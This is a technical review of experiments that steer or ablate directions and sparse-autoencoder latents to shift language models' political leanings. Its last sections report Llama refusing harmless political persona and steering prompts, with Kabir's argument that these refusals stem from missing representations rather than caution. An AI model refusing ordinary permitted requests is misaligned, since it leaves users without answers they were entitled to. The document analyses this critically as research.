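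Larger values of $\alpha$ gave more conservative essays in all three models. When the edit covered 64 or more heads, the correlation between $\alpha$ and the rated slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. In a linear fit, $\alpha$ would account for about 37%, 16% and 15% of the variation in slant, so even in Llama 2 most of the variation has other causes. Still, an edit that merely damaged the model probably wouldn't move essays left when $\alpha$ was negative and right when it was positive. The essays became incoherent or incomplete when $\alpha$ was above 30 or below −30.

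The edits also worked on events from after Llama 2's training data ends. In examples from the conference slides, the prompt began with a neutral description of the 2023 strike by American car workers. The model wrote of a struggle for workers' rights when pushed left and called the strike unnecessary when pushed right. Its training data couldn't have included what each party said about that strike, so the edit must have affected something more general than stored positions.

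The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion, and smaller but still positive for free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suspect that the first two issues have a wider range of possible positions. Alternatively, the directions might overlap more with the model's representations of immigration than with those of free speech. The essay ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. The models also wrote much longer essays on gun control and climate change when steered left.

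### From essays to judgements and votes

If these directions control a general political leaning, they should also affect tasks other than writing opinions. Zhang applied the same kind of probes and the same formula to three such tasks in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

In the first task, the model judged whether a statement leaned liberal or conservative. Zhang had GPT-4o mini write 240 one-sentence statements in the names of 40 members of Congress on six issues. Llama 2 labelled most of them conservative when the edit pushed it left and liberal when the edit pushed it right, as though its reference point for the centre had moved. The table gives the correlation between $\alpha$ and the average label, which is negative when this pattern occurs.

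| Model | 8 heads edited | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

(Zhang codes liberal labels as +2 and conservative ones as −2, which should make the Llama 2 correlations positive, so the coding or the sign must be reversed somewhere. The contrast between models remains either way.)

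The results in the table are more mixed than Zhang's conclusion that the directions generalise well to this task. Each correlation comes from only seven averages, one for each steering strength, and measures how closely they follow a straight line, not how far they move. With seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and five of the fifteen don't. Llama 3.1 mostly shows the opposite pattern from Llama 2, and its correlation changes sign when the number of heads goes from 16 to 32 and again from 32 to 64. The edits clearly affect the judgement, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the effect from the probe alone.

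For the second task, Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or as a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. With the liberal persona, the models chose Biden almost regardless of the edit. With the conservative persona, steering Llama 2 to the right made it more likely to choose Biden, while Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction.

In a 2026 master's thesis that extends the study, Zhang suggests three reasons. Voting may depend on other representations, such as what the model associates with each candidate. The persona instruction may already have pushed the activations so far that the edit adds little. Alignment training may have taught the models to favour the answer that raters found more acceptable.

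The liberal persona may have stayed steady for a simpler reason, which is the wording of the prompt. The answer began with "The person would most likely vote for", which turns the question into one about how liberals and conservatives vote. A model can become more conservative and still predict that a liberal would vote for Biden. The steady liberal persona might then show that the edit leaves factual knowledge intact, as specificity requires. This doesn't explain why steering Llama 2 to the right moved its conservative persona toward Biden.

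In the third task, Llama 2 had to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally. According to GPT-5's ratings, its versions still moved left or right in the direction of the edit. In Zhang's example, the leftward rewrite of a statement on transgender rights added a phrase about "systemic oppression", while the rightward one was incoherent.

### Emotion directions move policy answers too

Steering along directions found for unrelated purposes can also change a model's political answers, which suggests that a partisan direction is not uniquely responsible for them. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models along emotion directions and gave them the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a voter's policy answers with those of the parties. In Mistral 7B, positive emotions moved individual answers to the left and negative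 ones moved them to the right.

The party rankings stayed fixed in all 84 steered conditions. If the ranking comes from counting matches, answers can change without changing the order. For example, if one party agrees with the model on 25 answers and another on 18, switching three answers from the first party's side to the second's makes the totals 22 and 21, and the first party still ranks higher. A study that reported only the ranking would have missed the effect, and the individual answers alone might have suggested that the model had changed its party.

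Hollbeck and colleagues also extracted a direction that contrasts moral reasoning based on rules with moral reasoning based on consequences. Steering Mistral along it changed the model's answers to moral dilemmas as expected, but the effect did not carry over to the political questions. So the emotion result probably isn't a general effect of steering Mistral along any meaningful direction.

This is evidence against uniqueness, but it is not conclusive. The emotion directions may overlap with a partisan direction, so that pushing along "joy" also pushes the model slightly to the left. One could measure the cosine between them, remove the shared part and steer again. If the answers still shifted, the emotion directions would affect them independently of the partisan direction. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* also reports successful steering with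 vectors for four separate political dimensions, so several political directions work.

The emotion result also comes from one model, Mistral. Qwen 2.5 7B gave fixed answers to 89% of the Wahl-O-Mat's statements and Gemma 2 9B to 95%, which left little for any edit to change. Mistral may be easy to move. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 mostly geopolitical issues, varying the wording, the arguments supplied and the language. An earlier version of Mistral 7B changed its stance on 19 of the 24 issues, more than any other model.

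### How the question format changes the reading

In the Wahl-O-Mat, the model agrees or disagrees with statements, while Tam and Kim and colleagues let the model write freely. The two formats can give different results for the same model, and an edit can change one result without changing the other.

Agree-or-disagree questions have a known problem with acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes. If agreeing is the liberal answer to 20 statements in a questionnaire and the conservative answer to the other 10, a model that agrees with everything gives 20 liberal answers and 10 conservative ones. An edit that makes it disagree with everything reverses those counts, so the model appears to have switched political sides when only its tendency to agree has changed. With 15 statements of each kind, the model would score as balanced both before and after the edit. If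 emotion makes a model more or less likely to agree, that could account for part of the Wahl-O-Mat shift. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds free-text answers to its five-point scale because of this problem, and because free-text answers are closer to how people use these systems.

*The Neutral Mask* argues that the left lean found in many earlier studies may be an artefact of forced-choice questions. A model that would otherwise list both sides has to pick an answer, and its default choices may happen to be scored as progressive. When Tam instead gave Llama 3.1 open sentence openings to complete, it wrote balanced text.

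But free text doesn't always remove the lean. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the unedited essays from all three models were on the liberal side of the scale. The prompt asked for a belief, which makes listing both sides less natural, so the demand for an opinion may matter more than the multiple-choice format. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 that found nearly the reverse of Tam's result. Multiple choice often led to neutrality or refusal, while free text was more opinionated and leaned further toward right-wing libertarian positions.

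Even within one format, a single pass through a test is a poor estimate of a model's position. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found this when it gave the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis, to eight models in 14 languages. It also found that the language of the questions can change the result. In Alali and colleagues' experiment, stances stayed the same under every prompting method in only 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. The effect of an edit that changes a few answers therefore has to be compared with the effect of rewording the question.

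Forced choice can also hide a real effect. Suppose a model's raw score for "agree" is 4 points above its score for "disagree", which gives "agree" a probability of 98%. An edit that narrows the gap by 1 point lowers this to 95%, and the recorded answer doesn't change. If the gap had been only 0.5, the same edit would have reversed the answer. Qwen and Gemma could therefore have undergone the same kind of internal shift as Mistral, even though their answers stayed the same. Recording the probabilities of both answers would reveal such a shift.

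## Amplifying or ablating single sparse-autoencoder latents

A partisan direction overlaps with many latents, so finding out what one latent does requires editing it alone and counting the model's answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) did this for several political latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. The experiment is early and the model is now old, and Anthropic called the findings preliminary and mixed.

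### Twenty-nine latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) lists the 29 latents that Anthropic picked from a dictionary of 34 million, mostly because their labels concerned social bias or politics. They include one latent for left-wing politics, two for Republicanism, one for opposition to abortion, one for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers, and six for neutrality or balance. Searching for "the neutrality feature" by label would therefore turn up at least six candidates.

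The edit multiplies the latent's direction by a steering factor and adds the result to the residual stream at every token. A factor of 0 leaves the model unchanged. A negative factor isn't an ablation, because it subtracts the direction even where the latent is off. Anthropic lists zeroing out a direction among the methods it had yet to try, so the study can't show whether any of these latents is necessary for the model's leaning.

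The edit also applies to the user's question, so it may change how the model processes the question as well as how it answers. Effects through earlier tokens are common. Guo and colleagues found 548 cases in which ablating a single latent had a non-negligible effect, and in 213 of them the latent was never active at the last token.

Anthropic first looked for steering strengths that leave the model usable. It tested the model at nine factors between −20 and 20 on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. For all 29 latents, accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. The text also got worse at high factors. Asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unedited model offered several continuations, some with "he" and some with "she". With the latent for awareness of gender bias at 5, it wrote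 "she" and added a note about nursing as a mostly female profession. At 12, it rambled about elementary school teachers. Newer SAEs have the same problem. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that strong clamping pushes the model out of its normal range with every SAE method it compares.

### What the political latents did

The political questions were multiple-choice items about abortion and immigration from a dataset written by a language model. Anthropic sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many opposed abortion or immigration. The table shows how the share of such answers changed, in percentage points, as the factor rose from −5 to 5. A dash means Anthropic plots the result but doesn't give a number.

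| Latent | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to abortion | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing politics | −47 | about −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | – | +3.9 |
| Discrimination awareness | – | −25 |

A 50-point rise must start at or below 50% and end at or above it, so the anti-abortion latent either flips the model on abortion or comes close. But both ends of the range are edited models. Without the figure at 0, we can't tell how much of the rise came from amplifying the latent and how much from pushing it below zero, and only the effect of amplifying it bears on sufficiency.

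Steering against the left-wing latent did not make the model right-wing on immigration. Anti-immigration answers fell from 25% to nearly zero as the latent's factor rose. If the 25% is the value at −5, three quarters of the answers still favoured immigration at the lowest factor in Anthropic's safe range. The unsteered model gave about the same share of anti-immigration answers (24.2%) when a prompt told it to take a balanced view.

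The obvious candidates for a right-wing latent are the two for Republicanism, but Anthropic gives no figures for them, and their labels are ambiguous. "Republicanism, republican thought and ideas" could refer to the American party or to the theory of government without a monarch. If it means the theory, the latent would be a poor match for questions about abortion.

### An abortion latent that moves immigration answers

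Surprisingly, the table shows that the anti-abortion latent moved immigration answers more than five times as far as the latent about immigrants taking jobs. Anthropic had not seen the anti-abortion latent activate on text about immigration, and suspected that the concepts behind the latents are correlated.

In the appendix, Durmus and colleagues compare steering with prompting. They told the unsteered model what to believe about abortion, in prompts that never mention immigration, and then asked it questions about both topics. The table compares the gap in answers between opposite prompts with the effect of the anti-abortion latent.

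| What changed | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers | Second change divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, from −5 to 5 | +50 | +21.6 | 0.43 |
| Prompt, from "generally support" to "generally oppose" | +70.2 | +35.2 | 0.50 |
| Prompt, from "strongly support" to "strongly against" | +55.0 | +7.6 | 0.14 |

With the moderate prompts, about the same share of the effect spilled over to immigration as with the latent. The latent could therefore have this effect without representing anything about immigration or conservatism in general. The model may infer a person's other views from their opposition to abortion, whether that opposition is introduced by a prompt or by the latent. The strong prompts are harder to explain, because a model told to support unrestricted abortion rights gave anti-immigration answers 40.9% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the milder version of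 the prompt. Anthropic concluded only that both methods have side effects that are hard to predict.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) defines the specificity of an ablation as the change in the intended feature divided by the average change in all the others, and treats a ratio near 1 as no better than general disruption. The paper uses synthetic data, where the true features are known, so its measure applies only loosely here. The anti-abortion latent's ratio would be 50 to 21.6, or about 2.3, if immigration were the only other topic. The ratio for the latent for awareness of gender bias is less than 1, since a score for gender bias rose by 10% and one for age bias by 13% as the latent's factor rose from −5 to 5. These ratios may be too low, because Anthropic singled out striking off-target effects and a true average would include topics that barely moved.

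### The neutrality latents

The bias scores come from BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), which asks about people from different social groups. Many of its questions can't be answered from the text given, and the score rises when the model answers them with a stereotype. Amplifying either of two latents, labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower the scores in all nine categories. Amplifying the second latent by a factor of 5 lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% compared with the unedited model, but lowered the overall score by only about 3%.

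This was the study's most encouraging result, and it may have occurred because the latents made the model more likely to answer that the text doesn't contain the answer, which BBQ allows. That would lower every bias score without changing any stereotype, and would reduce accuracy somewhat on questions that the text does answer. The neutrality latent did reduce accuracy slightly, but the multiple-perspectives latent did not, so this explanation may fit only the neutrality latent.

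The political neutrality latent raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutrality on the issue. If each question has two options, a model that ignored the content and answered at random would also score 50%. Either way, the share rises because the model started on the left, so someone who saw only these figures could mistake the latent for a weak conservative one.

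### Why a label can mislead

Anthropic chose the latents by their labels. A researcher or another language model writes each label by summarising what the passages that most activate the latent have in common. An article by opponents of abortion and an article attacking them could both activate a latent for opposition to abortion, so the label gives the topic but not which side the model will take if someone amplifies the latent. This is a reasonable explanation for why amplifying a latent for *awareness* of gender bias increased the measured bias.

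The summaries can also disagree. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts latents for inspection, has two machine-written labels for the same latent in GPT-2 Small, "mentions of political ideology" and "references to liberal ideology or related concepts". We would expect ablation to make the model less political if the first label is right, and less liberal if the second is. The labels can't tell us which effect ablation would have, because both come from the same kind of evidence.

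Even a close match between a latent and a behaviour doesn't guarantee that amplifying the latent will produce the behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines latents that are active when a small Qwen model declines to answer. One is associated with words like "sorry" and "oops" and is active in 97% of refusals, but amplifying it never produced an answer that opened with such words. Another is active in every refusal and does control the opening token. Judged by their activations alone, the two would have looked about equally important. The same search over the model's wrong answers found no comparable latent among all 32,768, so a single latent can be responsible for one behaviour while none is responsible for another, even in the same model and dictionary. Refusal is an easier case than political leaning, though, because the refusal latent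 mainly has to produce one token, while a political leaning shows up in answers to questions that have little wording in common.

Arad and colleagues base both of their scores, for tracking the input and for controlling the output, on the latent's decoder direction. They multiply it by the matrix that the model uses to convert its final activations into scores for each token. The twenty highest-scoring tokens are the ones the latent would promote if no later layer interfered. The *input score* is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions:

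$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{unedited}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Amplifying a latent with a high output score makes the model produce the words that the latent's direction promotes.

In the first half of the Gemma 2 models, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. Tam's edits and many others target the middle layers, where neither score is very informative. A low output score there doesn't mean that a latent has no effect, since it could change the answer on abortion from "agree" to "disagree" without promoting any of its own twenty words. The output score measures changes in vocabulary, so testing a political latent would also require counting the positions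 the model takes.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a latent's label can describe its effect at one steering strength but not at another. In their Qwen example, disclaimers gave way to philosophy, but the text was mostly repetitive. They found a clearer example in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent's label was about disclaimers and comparisons with humans. Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to three introspective questions contained a disclaimer. When they subtracted a moderate amount of the latent's direction, that share fell to 61.1%, and the share of answers in which the model called itself "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text was as varied as before, and a reader could not have predicted the "we" from the label. They then screened the fifty top-ranked Qwen latents and found no other clear example, partly because the text was already breaking down at the strengths where its style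 changed. We therefore can't tell how common such switches are.

### Do single latents steer well at all?

Steering with single latents did poorly in the first large comparison, *AxBench* (2025), which tested ways of getting two Gemma 2 models to work a given concept into their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one made it zero. On average, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, adding a difference between mean activations scored 0.239, and adding a single latent's direction scored 0.165.

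Arad and colleagues replied that the latents were badly chosen. They repeated the test on the larger Gemma model and dropped latents with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (*AxBench*) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning (*AxBench*) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Mean difference (*AxBench*) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Single latent (*AxBench*) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
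| Single latent, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Single latent, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is right if one compares the last row with the fourth. But their unfiltered run scored well above *AxBench*'s, a difference they attribute to different instructions or an unstable rater. Compared with that run, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also removes the concepts whose latents steer badly, while the scores for the other methods still average over all the concepts. The last row therefore shows that some latents steer well, but not that any given concept, such as conservatism, has such a latent.

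*Steering LLMs?*, a May 2026 reply to *AxBench*, improved the labels instead. Its method matches latents in the larger Gemma model to the tags that users put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, one of them about politics. It keeps the fifty best matches per forum and tunes the steering strength for each latent separately, whereas *AxBench* used one setting for all. On several forums, the latents did about as well as LoRA, but prompting still did better. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so better labels and tuned strengths may matter more than Arad and colleagues' filter. As in their study, the results cover only the selected latents.

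Both replies measure whether a model brings up a topic, not which side it takes. A latent that makes a model mention taxation in every answer would score well on *AxBench* even if the model argued for tax cuts half the time and against them the other half. The Anthropic study has gaps, but it measures political leaning more directly because it counted positions.

A later attempt to recreate Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, using the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tested whether several latents steer better than one. One well-chosen latent in a middle layer, at a carefully tuned strength, scored 0.44 on *AxBench*'s scale, compared with 1.67 for a prompt. Steering with eight Eiffel Tower latents from four layers was only marginally better than steering with one. The search for the best eight strengths was noisy and may have missed a better combination, or the latents may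 have been redundant, with each having most of the same effect as the others.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen got a larger benefit from combining latents. Amplifying three latents together put philosophical vocabulary into 88.9% of the Qwen model's recipes and repair instructions, compared with 55.6% when they amplified only one of the three enough to distort the activations about as much. The text was badly repetitive in both cases, so the result is more about vocabulary than usable steering.

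Some of the political work has also moved to groups of latents. *SAE-SSV* (2025) steers political polarity in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with weighted sets of latents. Their labels include "political clashes and ideological debates within the Democratic Party" and "political ideologies and their implications in legislation", which describe topics rather than positions. More recently, Tam's *The Neutral Mask* tested five individual political latents by steering them in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

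If several political latents are redundant, one of them can be sufficient to change the count without being necessary. Amplifying any one of them could change the count, while ablating it might do almost nothing because the others compensate.

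## The reported core political feature and the experiments behind it

The claim about a "core political feature" comes from a paper, Kabir (2025), that has since changed its title, author list and main experiment. In the August 2025 abstract, under the title *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong wrote that ablating such a feature produced consistent shifts in a model's reasoning, but the body of that version describes no such ablation. The third version, from June 2026, is titled *When Models Refuse* and lists Shariar Kabir as the only author. In it, Kabir ablated 71 latents at once in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Gemma refused to answer more often afterwards, and Kabir doesn't report that its answers became more conservative.

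### Statements, personas and arguments

Kabir compares the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 two-choice questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. The questions come from a dataset that Anthropic researchers generated with a language model. Kabir had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each question a topic ten times, with the topics listed in a different order each time, and kept the most frequent choice. Social welfare, general ideology and social equality make up 62% of the questions, while gun control has only five. Kabir set aside 126 questions for testing, with at least three from every topic, and used the other 874 to build steering vectors, so at most two of the questions behind those vectors were about gun control.

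Each test question appeared under nine conditions, which combined three persona settings (none, liberal or conservative) with three argument settings (none, liberal or conservative). A larger Llama model wrote the arguments. The conservative persona prompt tells the model that it is no longer an AI but a person whose beliefs include free-market capitalism, limited government and traditional family structures, and that it must answer only A or B. A model could get many of the answers right by matching each question to an item on this list, so success under this persona doesn't show that the model itself links low taxes to traditional families.

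Assigning a model a political persona changed its answers more than giving it arguments did. Gemma readily adopted both liberal and conservative personas, while Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social issues. Gemma's probability of giving a liberal answer also varied more across interventions, from 45% to nearly 100%, compared with 80% to 96% for Llama.

Both models answered less consistently as conservatives than as liberals, which Kabir interprets as a sign of unstable conservative representations. The difference may partly be a ceiling effect. If a model gives the liberal answer with probability $p$, the variance of its answer is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.02 when $p$ is 0.98 and about 0.25 when $p$ is 0.45. A model that starts close to 100% liberal will vary more if anything moves it toward the middle, however stable its representations are.

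### Why refusals need their own count

Kabir codes a liberal answer as 1, a conservative answer as 0, and a refusal or missing answer as null. Keeping the nulls separate matters a lot for Llama. Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after an edit, with these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal answers | 90 | 60 |
| Conservative answers | 10 | 15 |
| Refusals | 0 | 25 |
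| All non-liberal responses | 10 | 40 |
| Conservative share of the answers given | 10% | 20% |

Non-liberal responses quadruple after the edit, but most of the increase is refusals, and the model gives only five more conservative answers than before. Someone who counted only liberal answers might therefore mistake the refusals for a large conservative shift.

Leaving out the refusals doesn't fully solve the problem. The conservative share of the remaining answers doubles, but the model may have refused mainly on questions where it would otherwise have given a liberal answer. The true conservative share is 15% if all 25 missing answers would have been liberal and 40% if all would have been conservative, and we can't tell where in that range it lies. Llama refuses most on contentious issues, so the questions it does answer are not a fair sample. In the example, 80% of the answers given are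 still liberal, the same as Llama's lowest figure in Kabir's experiments, so Llama could have refused many questions and still produced that figure.

### Steering toward conservative answers

Kabir also steered the models without changing the prompt, at layer 20 in Gemma and layer 14 in Llama. The first method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages the difference between the activations for opposed answers over the $N$ training questions, and adds a multiple of the result to the residual stream:

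$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_n^{\text{pos}} - h_n^{\text{neg}}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

This is the mean-difference direction again, but computed from matched pairs.

The second method, steering target atoms (STA), uses an SAE to keep only part of that difference. For each latent $j$ it computes

$$\Delta a_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\bar a_{n,j}^{\text{pos}} - \bar a_{n,j}^{\text{neg}}\right), \qquad \Delta f_j = f_j^{\text{pos}} - f_j^{\text{neg}}$$

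where $\bar a$ is the latent's average activation on an example and $f$ is the share of examples on which it is on at all. A latent that is on in 80% of the positive examples and 50% of the negative ones has a $\Delta f$ of 0.3. STA steers with the latents that stand out on these two measures. It is more selective than CAA, but it still uses a group of latents, so its success wouldn't show that any one of them is responsible.

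Both methods gave the same contrast between the models. As Kabir pushed harder toward conservative answers, Gemma gave steadily more of them and rarely refused, while Llama mostly refused. Kabir concludes that Llama lacks the features needed to give conservative answers on many topics. But the same multiplier can be a much harsher edit in one model than in another, because the models differ in the length of their activations and steering vectors. If the push on Llama was larger relative to its activations, some of its null results could come from damage by the edit rather than missing features. Comparing the models at pushes of equal relative size would help rule this out.

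Kabir also places the models on a political scale with IDEAL, a method that political scientists developed for votes in legislatures. In one dimension, it estimates

$$P(y_{jk} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j \alpha_k - \beta_k)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the position of a model under condition $j$, $\alpha_k$ measures how sharply question $k$ separates the two sides, and $\beta_k$ shifts the point at which the answer changes. (A factor analysis served as a check that one dimension dominates the answers.) Gemma's positions under liberal and conservative steering formed two separate clusters, while Llama's overlapped.

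IDEAL can estimate a position from an incomplete set of answers, as it does for legislators who miss votes. But if a model refuses the questions on which steering would have changed its answer, the remaining answers will make the steering look weaker than it was. Llama's overlapping clusters may therefore result from its refusals, in which case they aren't separate evidence that Llama can't represent the two sides.

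### What the 7.3-fold difference counts

The study reports that Gemma activates 7.3 times as many political features as Llama. Kabir ran the 126 test statements through both models and counted every latent that activated, except those active only on the marker at the start of the text. The count isn't restricted to political latents, so one for commas, the word "government" or the beginning of a question counts as much as one for gun rights. Narrower counts in the study give smaller ratios.

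| What Kabir counts | Gemma | Llama | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents on for an average statement | – | – | 7.3 |
| Distinct latents on for any of the statements | 18,458 | 4,412 | 4.2 |
| Latents with $\Delta f > 0$ | 368 | 157 | 2.3 |
| Latents with $\Delta a > 0$ | 334 | 167 | 2.0 |
| Latents in the final selection | 71 | 16 | 4.4 |

The first two rows imply that the average Gemma latent in the count activates on about 1.7 times as many statements as the average Llama latent ($7.3 / 4.2$). A latent that activates on many different statements is less likely to represent a particular political issue. The two rows that compare opposed answers come closer to measuring political content, and in those rows Gemma has only about twice as many latents as Llama.

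How many latents come on also depends on the penalty used to train the SAE. Kabir took Gemma's SAE from *Gemma Scope*, a collection in which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) penalise the number of latents that are on instead of their total activation. A larger penalty makes the SAE use fewer latents and usually reconstruct the activation less well. They released several SAEs with different penalties for each location in the model. For the layer and dictionary size that Kabir used, the download page for Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res* lists five, averaging 13, 24, 43, 81 and 153 latents on per token. Neuronpedia lists the one with 81 under the name that Kabir gives.

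These autoencoders all describe the same layer of the same model, but their sparsity varies by a factor of nearly 12. Choosing a different one could therefore change Gemma's count by more than 7.3-fold without any change to Gemma. The effect on the number of latents per statement might be smaller, since one latent can be on at several tokens, but it would still be large.

The sparsity setting may explain only part of the difference. It would explain all of it only if Llama's SAE averaged about 11 active latents per token. *The Neutral Mask* uses a different SAE for the same Llama model, and that one keeps 64 latents active per token. If Kabir's SAE has a similar setting, the difference in settings accounts for a factor of only about 1.3.

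Another explanation is that the two SAEs don't fit their models equally well. Llama's SAE was trained on the base model, while Gemma's was trained on the instruction-tuned model that Kabir tested. Kabir notes the mismatch for Llama and cites earlier work suggesting that SAEs trained on base models still work after instruction tuning. Even if they work well enough for steering, they may give a distorted count, because instruction tuning can shift activations so that more or fewer latents pass their thresholds.

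Kabir acknowledges that SAEs depend heavily on their training data, but defends the comparison by arguing that both dictionaries have 131,000 entries and both SAEs were trained on similar text with no chats in it. Kabir names the Pile, a public collection of text, as the training data for the Gemma SAE, which appears to be wrong. According to Lieberum and colleagues, the SAEs for the base models were trained on text like Gemma's pretraining data, and only the suite for the instruction-tuned model was not. The mistake may come from Neuronpedia, which separately lists the dataset behind the example passages on its pages.

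A simple control would be to count latents on recipes or repair instructions too. If Gemma's SAE also activated about seven times as many latents on those, the ratio would reflect a general difference between the two SAEs or the two models rather than a difference in their politics.

### Topics are easier to read than positions

Kabir checked whether the latents' labels relate to politics. GPT-4o mini received the labels of the latents that a statement activated and had to choose the statement's topic from them. The prompt also contained the statement itself, with an instruction not to use it, so the test was not truly blind.

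With Gemma's labels, GPT-4o mini assigned a topic 212 times and was right 149 times (70%). With Llama's, it assigned one only 20 times and was right 13 times (65%). The labels were about equally reliable when they led to a topic, but Llama's rarely did. Kabir lists 34 statements about military spending among Gemma's successes, but in the results GPT-4o mini put those 34 under social welfare and got only 8 military ones right. It never correctly identified immigration, gun control or health care from either model's labels.

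GPT-4o mini also rated the labels of Gemma's latents as more coherent, which supports the idea that the Gemma SAE has better descriptions of political subjects. But neither test measures which political side the model's output will favor.

### From several hundred latents to 71

To choose latents for ablation, Kabir started with those that had a positive $\Delta a$ or $\Delta f$. This criterion is weak because even a latent unrelated to politics will rarely have a difference of exactly zero. For example, if the liberal answer was option A slightly more often than option B, a latent for the letter A could pass.

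Kabir next measured each latent's output score, a metric from Arad and colleagues that is high when amplifying a latent makes the model more likely to produce the words it promotes. Kabir used the prompt "In my opinion," and ended up with 71 latents for Gemma and 16 for Llama. The methods section doesn't give a cut-off, but at least 368 Gemma latents pass the first step, so some further rule must have removed most of them.

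The summary statistics for Gemma's output scores can't describe only the 71 latents. The highest score is 0.883 and none is below zero, so the average across 71 latents would be at least 0.012. The reported average is 0.0024, which requires at least 367 latents, so the statistics probably cover every latent that passed the first step.

If so, they also show how unequal the latents' scores are. Three quarters are no more than 0.000002. At most 702 latents can have passed the first step (368 plus 334, if none passed on both measures), so the scores sum to no more than 1.69. The best latent therefore accounts for more than half of the total.

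That latent's score measures control over words of any kind, so it doesn't show whether the latent is the core political feature. In Arad and colleagues' experiments, a latent that made Gemma write about hair scored 0.81. A latent that reliably added "however" after "In my opinion," could score as high. To find out whether the best latent matters for political answers, Kabir could ablate it alone, then ablate only the other 70, and count the liberal answers, conservative answers and refusals each time.

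The low scores aren't very informative either, because layer 20 is just before the midpoint of Gemma's 42 layers, where most latents score low. The score is also based on strong amplification, whereas Kabir's final experiment is an ablation. Ablating a latent has no effect if it is off when the model reads the test questions.

### More refusals after ablation

Kabir then set all 71 latents to zero in Gemma and asked the test questions again, with arguments included. Gemma had almost never refused before, but now it refused more often on most topics, although the highest rate marked in Kabir's chart is 17%.

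Kabir reports only the null responses from this experiment, not how the remaining answers divide between liberal and conservative. The selection favours latents that are more active for one side's answers, so if it worked, removing them should move the model toward the other side. Without the liberal and conservative counts, we can't check for that shift or use the experiment to test whether the latents are necessary for Gemma's political leaning. We also can't tell how much any one latent contributes, because Kabir removed all 71 together.

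Kabir reports no comparison with 71 other latents, so the increase in refusals might not depend on the latents being political. Arad and colleagues did include such a control when they tested the output score, comparing the latents above each cut-off with random sets of the same size, averaged over ten draws. The random sets did not significantly improve steering.

Purely random latents would be too weak a control for an ablation. Only about 81 of 131,000 latents are on at a typical token, so at least one of 71 random latents would be on at only about one token in 23. Ablating them would do almost nothing, and the political latents would look special merely because they are on more often. A fair control would use latents that are unrelated to politics but on as often and as strongly as the 71 political ones. It would also help to give the ablated model two-choice questions about cooking or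 geography. If it failed to choose A or B on those too, the ablation would have damaged something more general than its handling of politics.

### Refusal as a missing capability

Kabir argues that a model refuses a harmless political instruction when it lacks the representations it needs to reason from the requested point of view. Llama has few political features and refuses often, while Gemma has many and rarely refuses. When Kabir removes some of Gemma's political features, it starts to refuse too. On this account, Llama's refusals come from missing representations rather than caution, and they make the model less predictable without making it safer. The idea deserves attention because people usually attribute such refusals to safety training without checking whether the model could have answered.

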